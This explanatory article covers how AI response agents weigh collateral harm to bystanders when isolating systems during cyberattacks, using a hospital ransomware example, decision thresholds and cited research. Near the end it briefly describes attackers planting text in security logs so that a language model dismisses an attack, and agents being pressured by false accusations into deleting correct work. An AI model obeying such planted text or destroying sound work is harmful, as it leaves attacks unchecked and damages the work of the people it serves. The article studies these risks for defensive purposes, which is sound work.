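# Acceptable collateral harm when AI agents take fast emergency action

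## Emergency authority, bystanders and collateral harm

Some automated systems act in an emergency without waiting for a person. Security software cuts a computer off from its network when it detects an intrusion, and protective devices on a power grid disconnect customers when supply falls short. Such actions can hurt people who had no part in causing the danger, but delay can hurt them more. Engineering, law and ethics all bear on how much harm a system may do to these people to stop something worse, and AI systems that choose the action themselves have made that question harder to answer.

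### The hospital server

Suppose that at three in the morning, an AI system monitoring a hospital's network detects a process on one server rewriting thousands of files, which then no longer open. This looks like ransomware, malicious software that encrypts an organisation's data so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The server holds the patient records. The AI system can isolate it within seconds, which would keep the encryption from reaching other machines but leave the night staff without access to their patients' allergy records, drug doses and test results. The engineer on call needs perhaps twenty minutes to log in and look.

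Isolating the server now would be an *emergency action*, a step that stops a fast-growing harm before the usual review can finish. A *response agent* is an AI system that can choose and carry out emergency actions itself, rather than only raise an alarm. The patients and the night staff are *bystanders*, people harmed by an emergency action who neither caused the danger nor ordered the action. Any harm the isolation does to them is *collateral harm*, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

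Some definitions are narrower. The scoring guide in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines "collateral impact" as unintended or unnecessary damage, but treats some damage as justified if the agent shows that its action was necessary and proportionate. Under the wider definition, a late dose of medicine counts as collateral harm even if isolating the server was plainly right, and whether the harm was justified is a separate question.

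The isolation is a form of *containment*, which means cutting off a computer, account or network address so that an intruder can go no further. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency NIST treats containment as preventing an incident from expanding and lists the removal of malware as separate work. If the process turns out to be a new backup job that compresses and encrypts old files, the agent has carried out a *false containment*, which means it has cut off something that was not part of any attack.

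Instead of isolating the server or leaving it alone, the agent may be able to use a *hold*, a short, reversible measure that causes little disruption and stops the danger growing while the agent or a person gathers evidence. The agent could suspend the one suspicious process, or stop the server from writing to other machines while the wards continue to read from it. Some products support part of this. Microsoft's security software, for example, lets customers exempt particular devices, processes and addresses from an isolation (amibarayev, 2025, *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation*). But a good hold does not always exist. If the encryption runs inside the records database's own process, suspending that process takes the records down too.

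The *action threshold* is the probability of a real threat above which acting now is expected to do less harm than waiting. It falls when waiting is more dangerous and rises when the action itself does more damage, so the same evidence might justify isolating a receptionist's laptop but not the records server. *Proportionality* separately requires that an action not cause excessive harm compared with the harm it is expected to prevent. Even an agent that is almost certain one server is infected can act disproportionately, for example by taking the whole building offline.

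The hospital can settle some of this before an emergency. It can give *advance authorisation*, which is permission for named actions under named conditions. For example, the agent may isolate any office computer, but it may isolate the records server only when two separate detectors agree and the wards have paper charts ready. The hospital can also install a *runtime shield*, a separate program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that break a fixed limit, such as "never isolate more than one clinical server at a time". Because the shield is separate, it still works when the agent's reasoning has gone wrong.

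On a power grid, the equivalent of isolating the server is *load shedding*, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers so that the rest of the grid keeps running. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home and loses power this way is a bystander in the same sense as the patient whose chart has disappeared.

### How much the machine decides

Emergency actions come from machines of very different kinds, and the amount of discretion they have differs accordingly.

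Fixed automation carries out a rule that a person wrote. A protective relay, for example, opens a circuit breaker when a measured quantity crosses a set value. In computer security, a response platform runs a script called a "playbook" when a particular event occurs. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), from Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, gives quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking a user's credentials as typical steps. Such automation has no discretion during an emergency because its designers made all the judgements in advance. A relay on the line to a hospital will cut power to the hospital as it would to any other load unless somebody planned for this beforehand.

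A learned controller is a model trained on data or in simulation to choose when to take which action from a set list, without an explicit rule for when to act. Microsoft describes a system that works partly in this way. Its software uses AI to connect signals from across a network and isolates a computer only on a high-confidence verdict. The company says it maintains the threshold at 99% precision, meaning that about 99 of every hundred machines flagged as under attack actually are. In one incident, the software chose to isolate a device because malicious code was already running there and had shown no sign of spreading, then used an ordinary playbook to do so. The software determines whether the conditions for acting hold and which permitted action fits, but Microsoft keeps the list of actions short. Automatic isolation applies to workstations, so it would not cover the hospital's records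 server. The isolation also expires after a time, and staff can lift it early.

A language-model agent has much more discretion. It is a model, trained mainly on text, that runs in a loop and uses tools to query logs and issue commands. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts static rules with agents that retain context between events, widen their search to related users and machines, and start containment themselves. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) presents one such agent, which reads a description of the network along with the alerts and estimates how far the attack has got. It predicts which alerts should come next, corrects its estimate when those alerts do not appear, and simulates the results of different sequences of actions.

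A language-model agent decides what the problem is, what evidence to look for, which command to issue and how widely to apply it. In the hospital, it could find out that the server feeds the intensive care unit and look for a hold. It could also misread a log and compose a command that no one had thought to forbid. The agent's discretion can therefore protect some bystanders from harm that a fixed rule would have caused, while exposing others to harm that the rule could not have caused.

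Governments have so far been cautious about using AI in machinery that controls physical processes. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the US and Australian cyber agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote with seven partner agencies, advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings, because they can be unreliable and can fabricate plausible data. According to the guidance, language models are typically used in business networks, and other machine learning is used closer to the equipment.

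### Where collateral harm comes from

It helps to sort collateral harm by how it arises, because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

The simplest cause is a wrong target. ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured response platform may mistake regular user or system behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. The backup job on the hospital server would be an example. Better evidence prevents such mistakes, but gathering it takes time, and people often act on suspicion. Parkview Health, a health system in Indiana and Ohio, disabled its network in October 2026 after suspicious activity. Patients lost their online portal, as DysruptionHub reported in *Suspected cyber incident blocks Parkview Health patient portal in Indiana and Ohio* (2026), and would have lost it for just as long whether or not the suspicion was correct.

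Harm to dependents arises when the agent hits the right target but other people were relying on it. Better detection does not prevent this harm, because wards lose their records even when the agent is right about the ransomware. Staff then have to document care and order drugs on paper and watch for the resulting risks to patients, which are among the tasks AMC PSO's *Patient Safety Alert Issue 32 Cybersecurity* lists for planning for such outages. Jackson Hospital had a similar disruption when its IT team shut down all the hospital's computers as soon as it found an attack. For several hours, staff processed physicians' notes and prescriptions by hand, ABC17 News reported. The attackers had encrypted a server of non-critical documents, and the emergency room's charting system looked likely to stay offline for the rest of the week. The team then checked the machines and reconnected them one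 by one, according to Elgan (2022). The shutdown may well have been worth the hospital-wide switch to paper, though nobody can observe how far the attack would otherwise have gone.

It can be hard to tell from the machine under attack which other machines depend on it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a response agent, gives the example of quarantining a network's only working DNS server, the machine that turns names into network addresses. Every computer that relies on the server then has trouble looking up names, including those the attacker never touched.

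An emergency action that looked reversible in the plan can be hard to undo if the protective system itself fails. Microsoft's documentation page *Isolate machine* warns that a device which sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to another network, cannot reach the company's security service once it is isolated. The order to end the isolation normally travels over the same connection. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* tells customers in this position to copy a script to the computer and run it there by hand. In the hospital, the engineer might conclude at twenty past three that the alarm was false and click "release", but the machine would stay isolated until someone reached it.

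The last cause is displaced danger, where the action protects one place by moving the risk to another. After a cyberattack in October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system sent ambulances to other health systems in Albuquerque and Santa Fe for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery for the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). Employees had received a phone alert telling them to turn off and unplug all desktops. The hospital has the state's only Level 1 trauma centre, the grade equipped for the worst injuries, so no other hospital in the state could fully take its place. It is unclear how much of the disruption came from the intruders and how much from the unplugging, but some of the burden fell on patients in ambulances and on emergency departments that had not been attacked.

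One action can do harm in several of these ways at once. Isolating the records server could cut the wards off from their charts, be hard to reverse, and divert ambulances across town.

### The harm of waiting

Harm from inaction falls on the same people as collateral harm, though it isn't collateral harm because no emergency action caused it. KFF Health News reported in its *Health Brief* that a ransomware attack on Ascension, one of the largest health systems in the United States, locked clinicians out of patient records and medication systems for weeks. Jackson Hospital's staff were mostly back on their computers within hours. The two attacks differed in too many ways to prove that a fast shutdown works, but the comparison gives an idea of the harm that inaction may cause. A hospital that counts only the harm its agent causes will rate an agent that never acts as perfect.

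Speed matters because harm can grow faster than people can confer. In the incident that Microsoft describes at QNET, a direct-selling company, 128 seconds passed between the first detection and the completed isolation, and the software took 102 of them to reach a decision. An analyst who had to open the alert, read it and ask a colleague would probably have taken longer. CISA warned in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that attackers now use language-model tools to raise the speed and scale of intrusions. Some intrusions still give a person an hour to think, but the sudden loss of a large power station can destabilise a power grid within seconds, which is too fast for a person to deliberate.

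### Two rules that fail

A rule of "never harm a bystander" can lead to more harm than it prevents, because it covers only the harm an agent causes and not the harm it allows. In the hospital, the agent would have to leave the server connected, since isolating it is bound to hurt somebody a little. If the ransomware is real, it may then spread to the pharmacy and the laboratory and do far more harm to the patients the rule was meant to protect. The rule would also forbid all load shedding, even though the customers who keep their power may lose it anyway when the whole grid goes down. Changing the rule to "never *knowingly* harm a bystander" is worse in one respect, because an agent that never checks who depends on a server would always comply.

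"Always stop the threat" has better official backing, and a ransomware checklist from CISA, the US cyber security agency, comes close to it. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!* tells organisations to isolate affected systems immediately, starting with those critical to daily operations, and to take the network offline at the switch if several parts of it seem affected. This is a sensible default for an ordinary office, where the main harm is lost work. In a hospital, patients depend on the critical systems, so isolating them could put patients at risk. The checklist does recognise that stopping an attack can do too much harm. It reserves powering down for devices that staff cannot disconnect in any other way, because cutting the power destroys evidence in the computer's memory. If this is a reason to hold back, it is hard to see why the loss of a patient's medication chart would not be.

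The rule also sets no limit on collateral harm. Taken literally, it would let an agent shut down a hospital's whole network to stop a nuisance on one laptop. An attacker who wants the records offline could also exploit the rule without encrypting anything, if imitating the signs of ransomware is enough to make the hospital's agent disconnect the records.

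## Deciding whether to act now, hold or wait

Each of those rules counts only the harm of acting or only the harm of waiting. A better rule compares the two, and it has to work while the agent is still unsure whether the threat is real.

### The action threshold

In the hospital example, let *p* be the probability that the process on the records server is ransomware. Let *C* be the collateral harm of isolating the server, and *G* the extra damage ransomware would do in the twenty minutes before the engineer has looked. Both are in ward-hours, where one ward-hour is one ward without its records for one hour. Assume for now that the engineer's check is always right.

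If the agent isolates the server at once, the hospital pays *C* whether or not the threat is real. If the agent waits and the process turns out to be a backup job, the hospital pays nothing. If it turns out to be ransomware, the engineer has to isolate the server anyway, so the hospital pays *C* as well as *G*. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of *p*(*C* + *G*), and acting now is better when *C* is smaller than that, which means when

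*p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If *C* is 10 ward-hours and *G* is 25, the threshold is 10/35, or about 0.286. At *p* = 0.3, the expected loss is 10 ward-hours from acting and 10.5 from waiting, so the agent should isolate the server. At *p* = 0.2, the expected loss from acting is still 10 but from waiting it is only 7, so the agent should wait. Close to the threshold the two options differ very little (by half a ward-hour at *p* = 0.3), so there isn't much point in working out whether *p* is 0.28 or 0.30.

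The agent should isolate the server, even though it is probably just running a backup, because a wrong delay does two and a half times as much harm as a wrong isolation. Rearranging the inequality shows that the agent should act when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. The harm of isolating an infected server drops out because the hospital will bear it either way. Isolation harm therefore counts only when the server is not infected, and staff can often lift a false containment early. If isolating the server during a backup does 4 ward-hours of harm instead of 10, because the engineer reconnects it after twenty minutes, the threshold falls to 4/29, or about 0.14. An agent can reasonably take an easily reversed action on weaker evidence.

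### What a hold is worth

Now suppose the agent can stop the server from writing to other machines while the wards continue to read from it. This hold does 1 ward-hour of harm and stops the damage from growing. The engineer then investigates and isolates the server only if the threat is real, so the expected harm is 1 + *pC* ward-hours. At *p* = 0.3 this is 4 ward-hours, far less than with either alternative.

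| Probability of a real threat | Act now | Wait | Hold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | Hold |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | 4 | Hold |
| 0.95 | 10 | 33.25 | 10.5 | Act now |

With these numbers, the hold is the best choice for any *p* between 0.04 and 0.9. Its value is the expected number of ward-hours it saves compared with the next best option. At *p* = 0.3, that is 6 ward-hours. The value peaks at the action threshold, where acting and waiting would lose the same expected number of ward-hours and the agent has the most to gain from finding out more.

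Medicine has a similar rule. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two threshold probabilities for a physician who suspects a disease. The physician should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the higher one, and test only if it is in between, because a test carries risks of its own. For the response agent, the disruption caused by a hold corresponds to the risks of a test.

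### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumed a perfect check, a known *C* and a hold that works, and an agent on a real network may have none of these.

Suppose the engineer misses one real attack in ten and mistakes one harmless process in ten for an attack, and that a missed attack eventually does 200 ward-hours of harm. At *p* = 0.2, the expected harm from waiting rises from 7 to 11.1 ward-hours, and most of the increase comes from missed attacks. The figure for isolating the server stays at 10, provided that nobody reconnects it because of the same faulty check, so isolating is now better than waiting. The threshold above which this is true falls from *p* = 0.286 to about 0.18. The hold also depends on the check, so its expected harm rises from 3 to 7.6, but it is still the least harmful option. If no result of the check would change anyone's decision, waiting for it adds harm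 without any benefit.

An agent that is uncertain about *C* can still apply the rule by using the average, but the uncertainty gives it a reason to check before acting. Suppose that nine times in ten the wards have a working copy of the records and isolating the server causes 2 ward-hours of harm, while one time in ten the copy is broken and isolation causes 82. The average is still 10, and at *p* = 0.3 an agent that knows only the average isolates the server. If a query lasting a few seconds can show whether the copy works, the agent can isolate when it does and wait when it doesn't, which reduces the expected harm from 10 ward-hours to about 5.

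A hold can be unreliable and still be worth using. If it stops the damage only half the time, the expected harm at *p* = 0.3 is 7.75 ward-hours, and it beats isolation if it works more than one time in five. The main danger is that an intruder notices the hold and speeds up. If half the holds failed and each failed hold led to 60 ward-hours of extra damage instead of 25, the expected harm would be 13 ward-hours, which is worse than doing nothing until the engineer has looked.

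### Why an alarm is weak evidence

The rule requires a value for *p*, which can be low even after a good detector raises an alarm. For example, suppose a detector catches 99% of real threats and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, on a network where one event in 1,000 is a real threat. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are real threats, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

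People who overlook how rare the threat is, and take *p* to be something like 99%, commit the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic treatment for computer security. Its example is a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, catching only 70% of intrusions reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

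Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore such a detector. A response agent that isolates a machine at every alarm has the opposite problem, because it acts on all the false alarms too. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is wasteful when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In the hospital example, a hold avoids this dilemma. A *p* of 0.09 is well below the 0.286 threshold for isolating the server but above the 0.04 threshold for a hold, so a single alarm justifies only the hold.

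Microsoft reports 99% precision for its automatic isolation, which is hard to achieve when real threats are rare. If one event in 1,000 were a real threat, a detector that catches 99% of threats would reach that precision only if it raised a false alarm on about one in 100,000 harmless events.

### How long to gather evidence

If one alarm isn't enough, the agent can look for more evidence. An alarm from a second detector with the same error rates would raise *p* from 9% to about 91%, provided the two detectors' errors were independent. If both detectors mistake heavy encryption for ransomware, the same backup job will set off both, and their agreement adds little evidence of an attack.

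Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, described how to decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop collecting more and choose, with risks of error that the investigator sets beforehand. After each observation, the investigator calculates how many times more likely that observation is if the threat is real than if it isn't, and multiplies the running ratio by that number. A high enough ratio means "act", a low enough one means "stand down", and anything in between means "keep looking". For a 1% risk of each kind of error, the boundaries are roughly 99 and 1/99. If every observation were twice as likely during an attack as otherwise, seven in a row would cross the upper boundary. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average.

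The base rate still matters. When one event in 1,000 is a real threat, a ratio of 99 only brings *p* to 9%, just as the single alarm did. Reaching the hospital's threshold of 0.286 would take evidence that favours an attack by about 400 to 1, which means nine such observations instead of seven. An agent using Wald's test with a textbook 1% error risk would therefore isolate the server too early.

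Wald's test also assumes that the true answer stays the same throughout. But a server may run normally for months before somebody attacks it, and the test then wrongly counts all the earlier observations as evidence that nothing is wrong. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for this case, known as quickest change detection. The best known is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It adds up the logarithms of the same likelihood ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long quiet period can't offset evidence of a later attack. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

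In the survey's example, the average of a noisy signal shifts after 500 samples by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to see by eye. With the alarm level at 2, CUSUM detects the change 60 samples later. With the level at 1, it would have reacted faster but also raised a false alarm at sample 112. At 60 samples a second, that delay lasts one second, which is harmless in many settings, but at one sample a day it lasts two months.

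No method avoids this trade-off. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is about |log *α*| / *D*, where *α* is the false-alarm rate and *D* measures how different the signal looks after the change. Each tenfold reduction in the false-alarm rate therefore adds about 2.3/*D* samples of delay. For the faint shift in the example, *D* is 0.005, so the extra delay is about 460 samples. If the shift were ten times larger, the extra delay would be about 5 samples. Noisy ransomware that rewrites thousands of files is like the large shift, so an agent can be strict about false alarms with little added delay. A patient intruder who imitates ordinary work is more like the faint shift, so the same strictness would delay detection much longer.

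*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that without some assumption about how likely an attack is to start at any given time, the probability of a false alarm has no clear definition, so engineers use the average time between false alarms instead. A hospital could set its change detector to raise an average of one false alarm a month, but it would still need an estimate of how often attacks happen to calculate the *p* that the action threshold requires.

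### Response as optimal stopping

Neither method covers what the agent does after gathering evidence. Research on optimal stopping, the mathematics of choosing the best moment to act, treats gathering evidence and responding to it as one problem. At every step, the defender either continues or "stops" by taking a defensive action. The defender can't see whether an intrusion is under way but keeps updating an estimate of its probability from alerts and login attempts. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) proved that, when only one action is available, it is best to act once this probability passes a fixed threshold. This resembles the action threshold above, except that the defender can reconsider after every new piece of evidence instead of waiting for one decisive check.

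Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, extended this to several actions in a fixed order. Their defender first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, and finally blocks all incoming traffic, which shuts out the attacker and every legitimate user. If an intrusion is more likely when there are more alerts, the best policy has a separate confidence threshold for each action, each at least as high as the one before, so blocking all traffic requires at least as much confidence as either earlier step.

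A software defender learned the thresholds by trial and error in simulation and was then tested on an emulated network of 31 components. It earned a point for each step in which the service stayed up and lost up to ten for each step of an intrusion. It stopped nearly every attack and did almost as well as an ideal defender that knew exactly when the attack began. Acting on every alert did much worse. However, when the defender had been trained against stealthier attackers, whose traffic looked almost normal, it was more likely to act before any attack had started, which in a hospital would be a false containment.

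Hammar and Stadler's attacker followed a script, and their defender learned when to act but not which action to choose. Le and Stadler (2026) later removed the second restriction in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, training a defender for an industrial network that controlled two water tanks. It could reset one supervisory computer, one tank's process, or everything at once, and each reset carried a penalty. On the emulated network, it did nearly as well as a defender that could see the attacker's every move. But Le and Stadler had not yet included operational safety, which would rule out some resets altogether in a real plant. Keeping the probability up to date may also be difficult, because the defender has to combine alerts from several parts of a network (*ADAPTD*, 2026).

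### Putting a price on the response

These thresholds all depend on the costs someone enters. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) was an early attempt to set them out. It separated the damage an attack does, the cost of responding, the penalty for treating a legitimate user as an attacker, and the cost of running the detector. Its rule was to respond only if the damage exceeded the cost of the response, and otherwise to just record the event. An attacker taking full control of a machine from within scored 100 for damage and 40 for the response, so the system should respond. Scanning the network scored 2 for damage and at least 5 for the response, so the system should only record it.

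On simulated military network traffic from 1998, ignoring every attack would have lost 38,256 points, and perfect detection with this rule would have lost 24,046. Lee and colleagues' detectors lost between 24,646 and 25,776 points when they followed the rule, and between 27,105 and 28,255 when they responded to everything they detected. The detectors with the fewest errors did not always lose the fewest points, because missing one damaging attack can lose more points than missing many trivial ones.

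However, the rule treats every alarm as real, a weakness that matters for bystanders. The penalty for disturbing a legitimate user counts in the final total but not in the decision to respond. Adding it is easy. If the response fully prevents the damage, responding is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the alarm is real, exceeds (response cost + penalty) / (damage + penalty). For the takeover from within, the threshold is 70/130, or 0.54, if the penalty is 30, the damage score for an attack that puts a service out of action. The original rule would respond to an alarm with a 9% chance of being real, which is far below this threshold.

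The threshold for automatic action can depend heavily on the estimated cost of acting. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) uses the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment, to set a threshold for automatic network isolation. It puts the cost of containment at $15 million, the average loss from an attack at $92.58 million and the chance that an attack succeeds at 0.739. Dividing the first figure by the product of the other two gives a threshold of 0.219. The $15 million equals the ransom that Caesars reportedly paid, which tells us little about what a shutdown costs. MGM shut down its own systems by hand and lost over $100 million, partly because reservations, room keys and slot machines stopped working. If $70 million of that loss came from the shutdown rather than the intruders, the same formula would give a threshold above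 1, meaning the software should never isolate the network.

### Objections to the rule

A single total doesn't show who bears the harm. Ten ward-hours might mean a small delay on each of ten quiet wards or a night without drug charts in intensive care, and the rule treats these as equal. Often the total leaves out bystanders. Hossain and Calboreanu count the company's losses, so a hotel guest locked out of a room matters only as far as it costs the company money. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* minimises recovery time, counting a few seconds for isolating a computer and about half an hour for scanning and reconfiguring the affected systems. This total excludes the effect on people who were using the computer, so isolating it appears to do almost no harm.

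Giving serious harm more weight helps somewhat, but Lee and colleagues themselves warn that expressing every cost in one unit is usually misleading. It seems better to record the expected harm to each group separately, exclude any action that exceeds a group's limit, and use the total only to choose among the remaining actions. The objection is therefore correct about the total, but the agent still needs to compare acting with waiting.

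An adversary can also distort *p*. Axelsson noted that attackers can gradually train a detector that learns normal behaviour to accept theirs as normal. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found that attackers can plant text in security logs that leads a language model to dismiss an attack as harmless, and that defences only partly prevent this. Manipulation can also push agents towards action. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how false accusations can lead agents to delete or roll back correct work.

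One remedy is to base *p* on evidence that the attacker can't write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes separating the log fields that a cloud provider generates from those that a client supplies, and using only the provider's fields to link events. Another remedy is to model the attacker as an opponent who adapts to the defender. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), the attacker holds back while the defender's suspicion is high and breaks off an intrusion when suspicion rises far enough. This accounts for an attacker who chooses when to act, but the defender still has to know what alerts look like with and without an intrusion, and forged evidence makes that knowledge unreliable.

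A hold offers some protection even when *p* is wrong. If an attacker fakes ransomware to make the agent isolate the records server, isolation would cause 10 ward-hours of harm, while a hold would cause only 1. Ten holds triggered by forged alarms would do as much harm as one isolation, so the agent would also need a limit on how often it can use a hold.

Rare catastrophes are harder to deal with. Suppose isolating the server very occasionally leads to a patient's death, and the hospital counts a death as 100,000 ward-hours. If this happens once in 10,000 isolations, the average *C* doubles from 10 to 20 and the threshold rises from 0.286 to 0.44. If it happens once in 1,000, the threshold is 0.81. The agent's decision therefore depends on the death rate, which no hospital will ever isolate its records server often enough to measure.

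Telling the agent to be cautious doesn't settle whether it should act or wait, because waiting can end in catastrophe too. In Hossain and Calboreanu's simulation, one attack in twenty causes a loss above $122.03 million. Using that figure instead of the average loss would lower their threshold for isolating the network from 0.219 to about 0.17. The agent would then isolate the network sooner, but similar caution about the harm from isolation would make it wait longer. Even the $122.03 million figure comes from ranges whose upper limits they chose in advance, so the simulation can't produce a disaster beyond those limits.

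A hospital can identify particular catastrophes beforehand and remove their causes, for instance by forbidding the agent to isolate the server until the wards have paper charts. The averages then have to cover only more ordinary harm, which staff have some chance of estimating. The drawback is that the agent will have to leave the server connected during a real ransomware attack if the charts aren't ready.

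## Estimating who will be harmed and limiting the action

The action threshold for the hospital's records server was based on the assumption that isolating the server would cause 10 ward-hours of harm. To estimate that harm, an agent has to know which wards use the server and how long they can manage without it. It can look up some of this in records the hospital prepares beforehand, and it can test the action on a copy of the network.

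### Mapping what depends on what

The usual starting point is an inventory of computers, applications and network devices. Large organisations often keep one in a configuration database, which *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) defines as a repository of these assets and the dependencies between them. The hospital's database might record that the pharmacy system reads prescriptions from the records server, and that the drug cabinets on the wards receive orders from the pharmacy system. The agent would find by following these links that isolating the server may also stop the cabinets from working.

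*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes such a map as a graph in which each link has a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly trouble in one system spreads to the next. If we treat the weights as probabilities, with 0.9 for the link from the server to the pharmacy and 0.5 for the link from the pharmacy to the cabinets, trouble in the server has a 45% chance of stopping the cabinets.

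Each system in that graph also has a criticality rating, which measures how bad it would be if an attacker took it over. A high rating is a reason to act sooner. Microsoft uses the ratings this way and reports stopping attacks on high-value assets several days earlier in 40% of triggered incidents. But a records server is also critical in the sense that wards can't easily do without it. An agent that used only this rating would be quickest to isolate the machines that bystanders need most, so it needs a separate rating for the harm of taking each system offline.

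That second rating depends on what people can fall back on. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) suggests a classification for firms that depend on AI components, which works equally well for servers. A component is "substitutable" if a replacement is available, "degradable" if the service can continue in a reduced form, such as staff doing the work by hand, and "irreducible" if there is no fallback. The records server is degradable when the wards have paper charts ready and irreducible when they don't, so its rating can change from one night to the next.

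Keeping all this accurate takes a lot of effort. *Integrating Network and Attack Graphs for Service-Centric Impact Analysis* (2025) traces the effects of an attack from the physical network up to the services people use, but it still depends on manual work and needs better estimates of the impact on each service. A map of machines is also unlikely to show when a particular patient is due a drug.

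### Trying the action on a copy

A *digital twin* is a copy of a system on which an agent can try an action first. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, combined a twin with a dependency map in GuardedAct, a safeguard for language models that repair faulty web applications. The model can propose only five types of action, such as restarting a service or rolling back its configuration. The twin replays the last five minutes of traffic, applies the action and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. The predicted harm, or "blast radius", is

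*B* = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

where the sum covers every service within three dependency links of the target. Here *w*(*s*) is the amount of traffic the service handles, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s*) is the fraction of the simulated time for which the service is much slower than before or returns many more errors.

Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials on a test application with five kinds of fault. A language model that acted directly degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. Restricting it to the five types of action cut this to 14.2%. The full system cut it to 5.2% but added about 8 seconds per action. More than half of the improvement came from restricting the types of action. Some of the rest may have come from people, because the full system passed 35% of actions to a human operator. Cai and colleagues measured the damage to the test application but did not report how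 closely the predictions matched it. The formula would need different weights in a hospital, because a six-bed intensive care unit generates little traffic and would hardly count.

*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a response agent with a more elaborate twin, a copy of a network of about 33 components. One language model reads the alerts and infers what the attacker did to which machines. The twin replays this attack, and if the effects differ from those in the real alerts and logs, the model revises its account once. A planner then decides which machine to recover first, and two more models propose recovery actions and turn them into commands. The twin runs the commands, and the agent discards any plan that doesn't work there.

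The agent achieved full recovery in 90%, 88% and 86% of trials in three attack scenarios, compared with 72%, 67% and 60% for the best general-purpose model in each. In one scenario, replaying the attack raised the share of attempts in which the model spotted a particular exploit from 15% to 65%. But in the simplest scenario, the model found on average 50% of the attack steps before the replay and only 60% after it. Planning took between 80 and 107 minutes, far too long for an agent that has to act before an engineer can log in. The method is better suited to recovery after a hold or an isolation has stopped the attack.

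None of these figures measures collateral harm. The agent minimises the time compromised machines stay unrecovered, and the twin checks whether a command has its intended effect, without counting who else loses a service. A companion paper on a five-server network, *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026), gives each machine an importance weight, but only to penalise leaving important machines until last. In both papers the agent carried out its recovery inside the twin, so nobody compared its predictions with what happened on a live network.

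*SENTINEL-RL*, from September 2026, proposes predicting collateral harm with a twin, a lightweight copy of the network. Its "Response Sandbox" tries a proposed containment on the twin, looks for cascading failures and attaches an impact report to the incident record. However, the paper gives no results for the sandbox. It reports a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87 at recognising attacks in recorded network traffic from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a median of 6.33 seconds from the first warning to a recommendation. The breakdown of that time has no sandbox step, so the delay the sandbox would add is also unknown. Isolating a computer in recorded traffic doesn't disconnect anyone, so the test could not have revealed any collateral harm.

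Therefore, no one has ever checked the harm these systems predict against real harm to people. A hospital could start during planned maintenance, when staff take the server offline anyway, by comparing the wards that have trouble with those the agent predicted would.

Even a good twin becomes less accurate as the live network changes. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a design for mobile networks, stops using its twin when it no longer matches the network closely enough. An imperfect twin may still help to choose between actions. In a simplified test in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), choosing the change with the best predicted outcome worked better than choosing the change whose course the twin could predict most accurately. A twin that underestimates all harm by half will still rank the responses correctly, but it will also halve *C*, so the agent will isolate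 the server on weaker evidence than it should.

### Narrowing the action

An agent that can't predict the harm precisely can still limit it by doing less. The simplest way is to act on fewer machines, for example by isolating only the server that shows signs of encryption.

The agent can also block only some of a machine's functions. Microsoft does this for the servers that handle logins and network addresses, because isolating them fully could disrupt the whole organisation. Its software restricts only the network functions that the attacker is using. The hold on the records server similarly stops it writing to other machines but lets the wards read from it. However, the attacker may be able to use whatever remains open, and Microsoft warns that every exception to an isolation weakens it.

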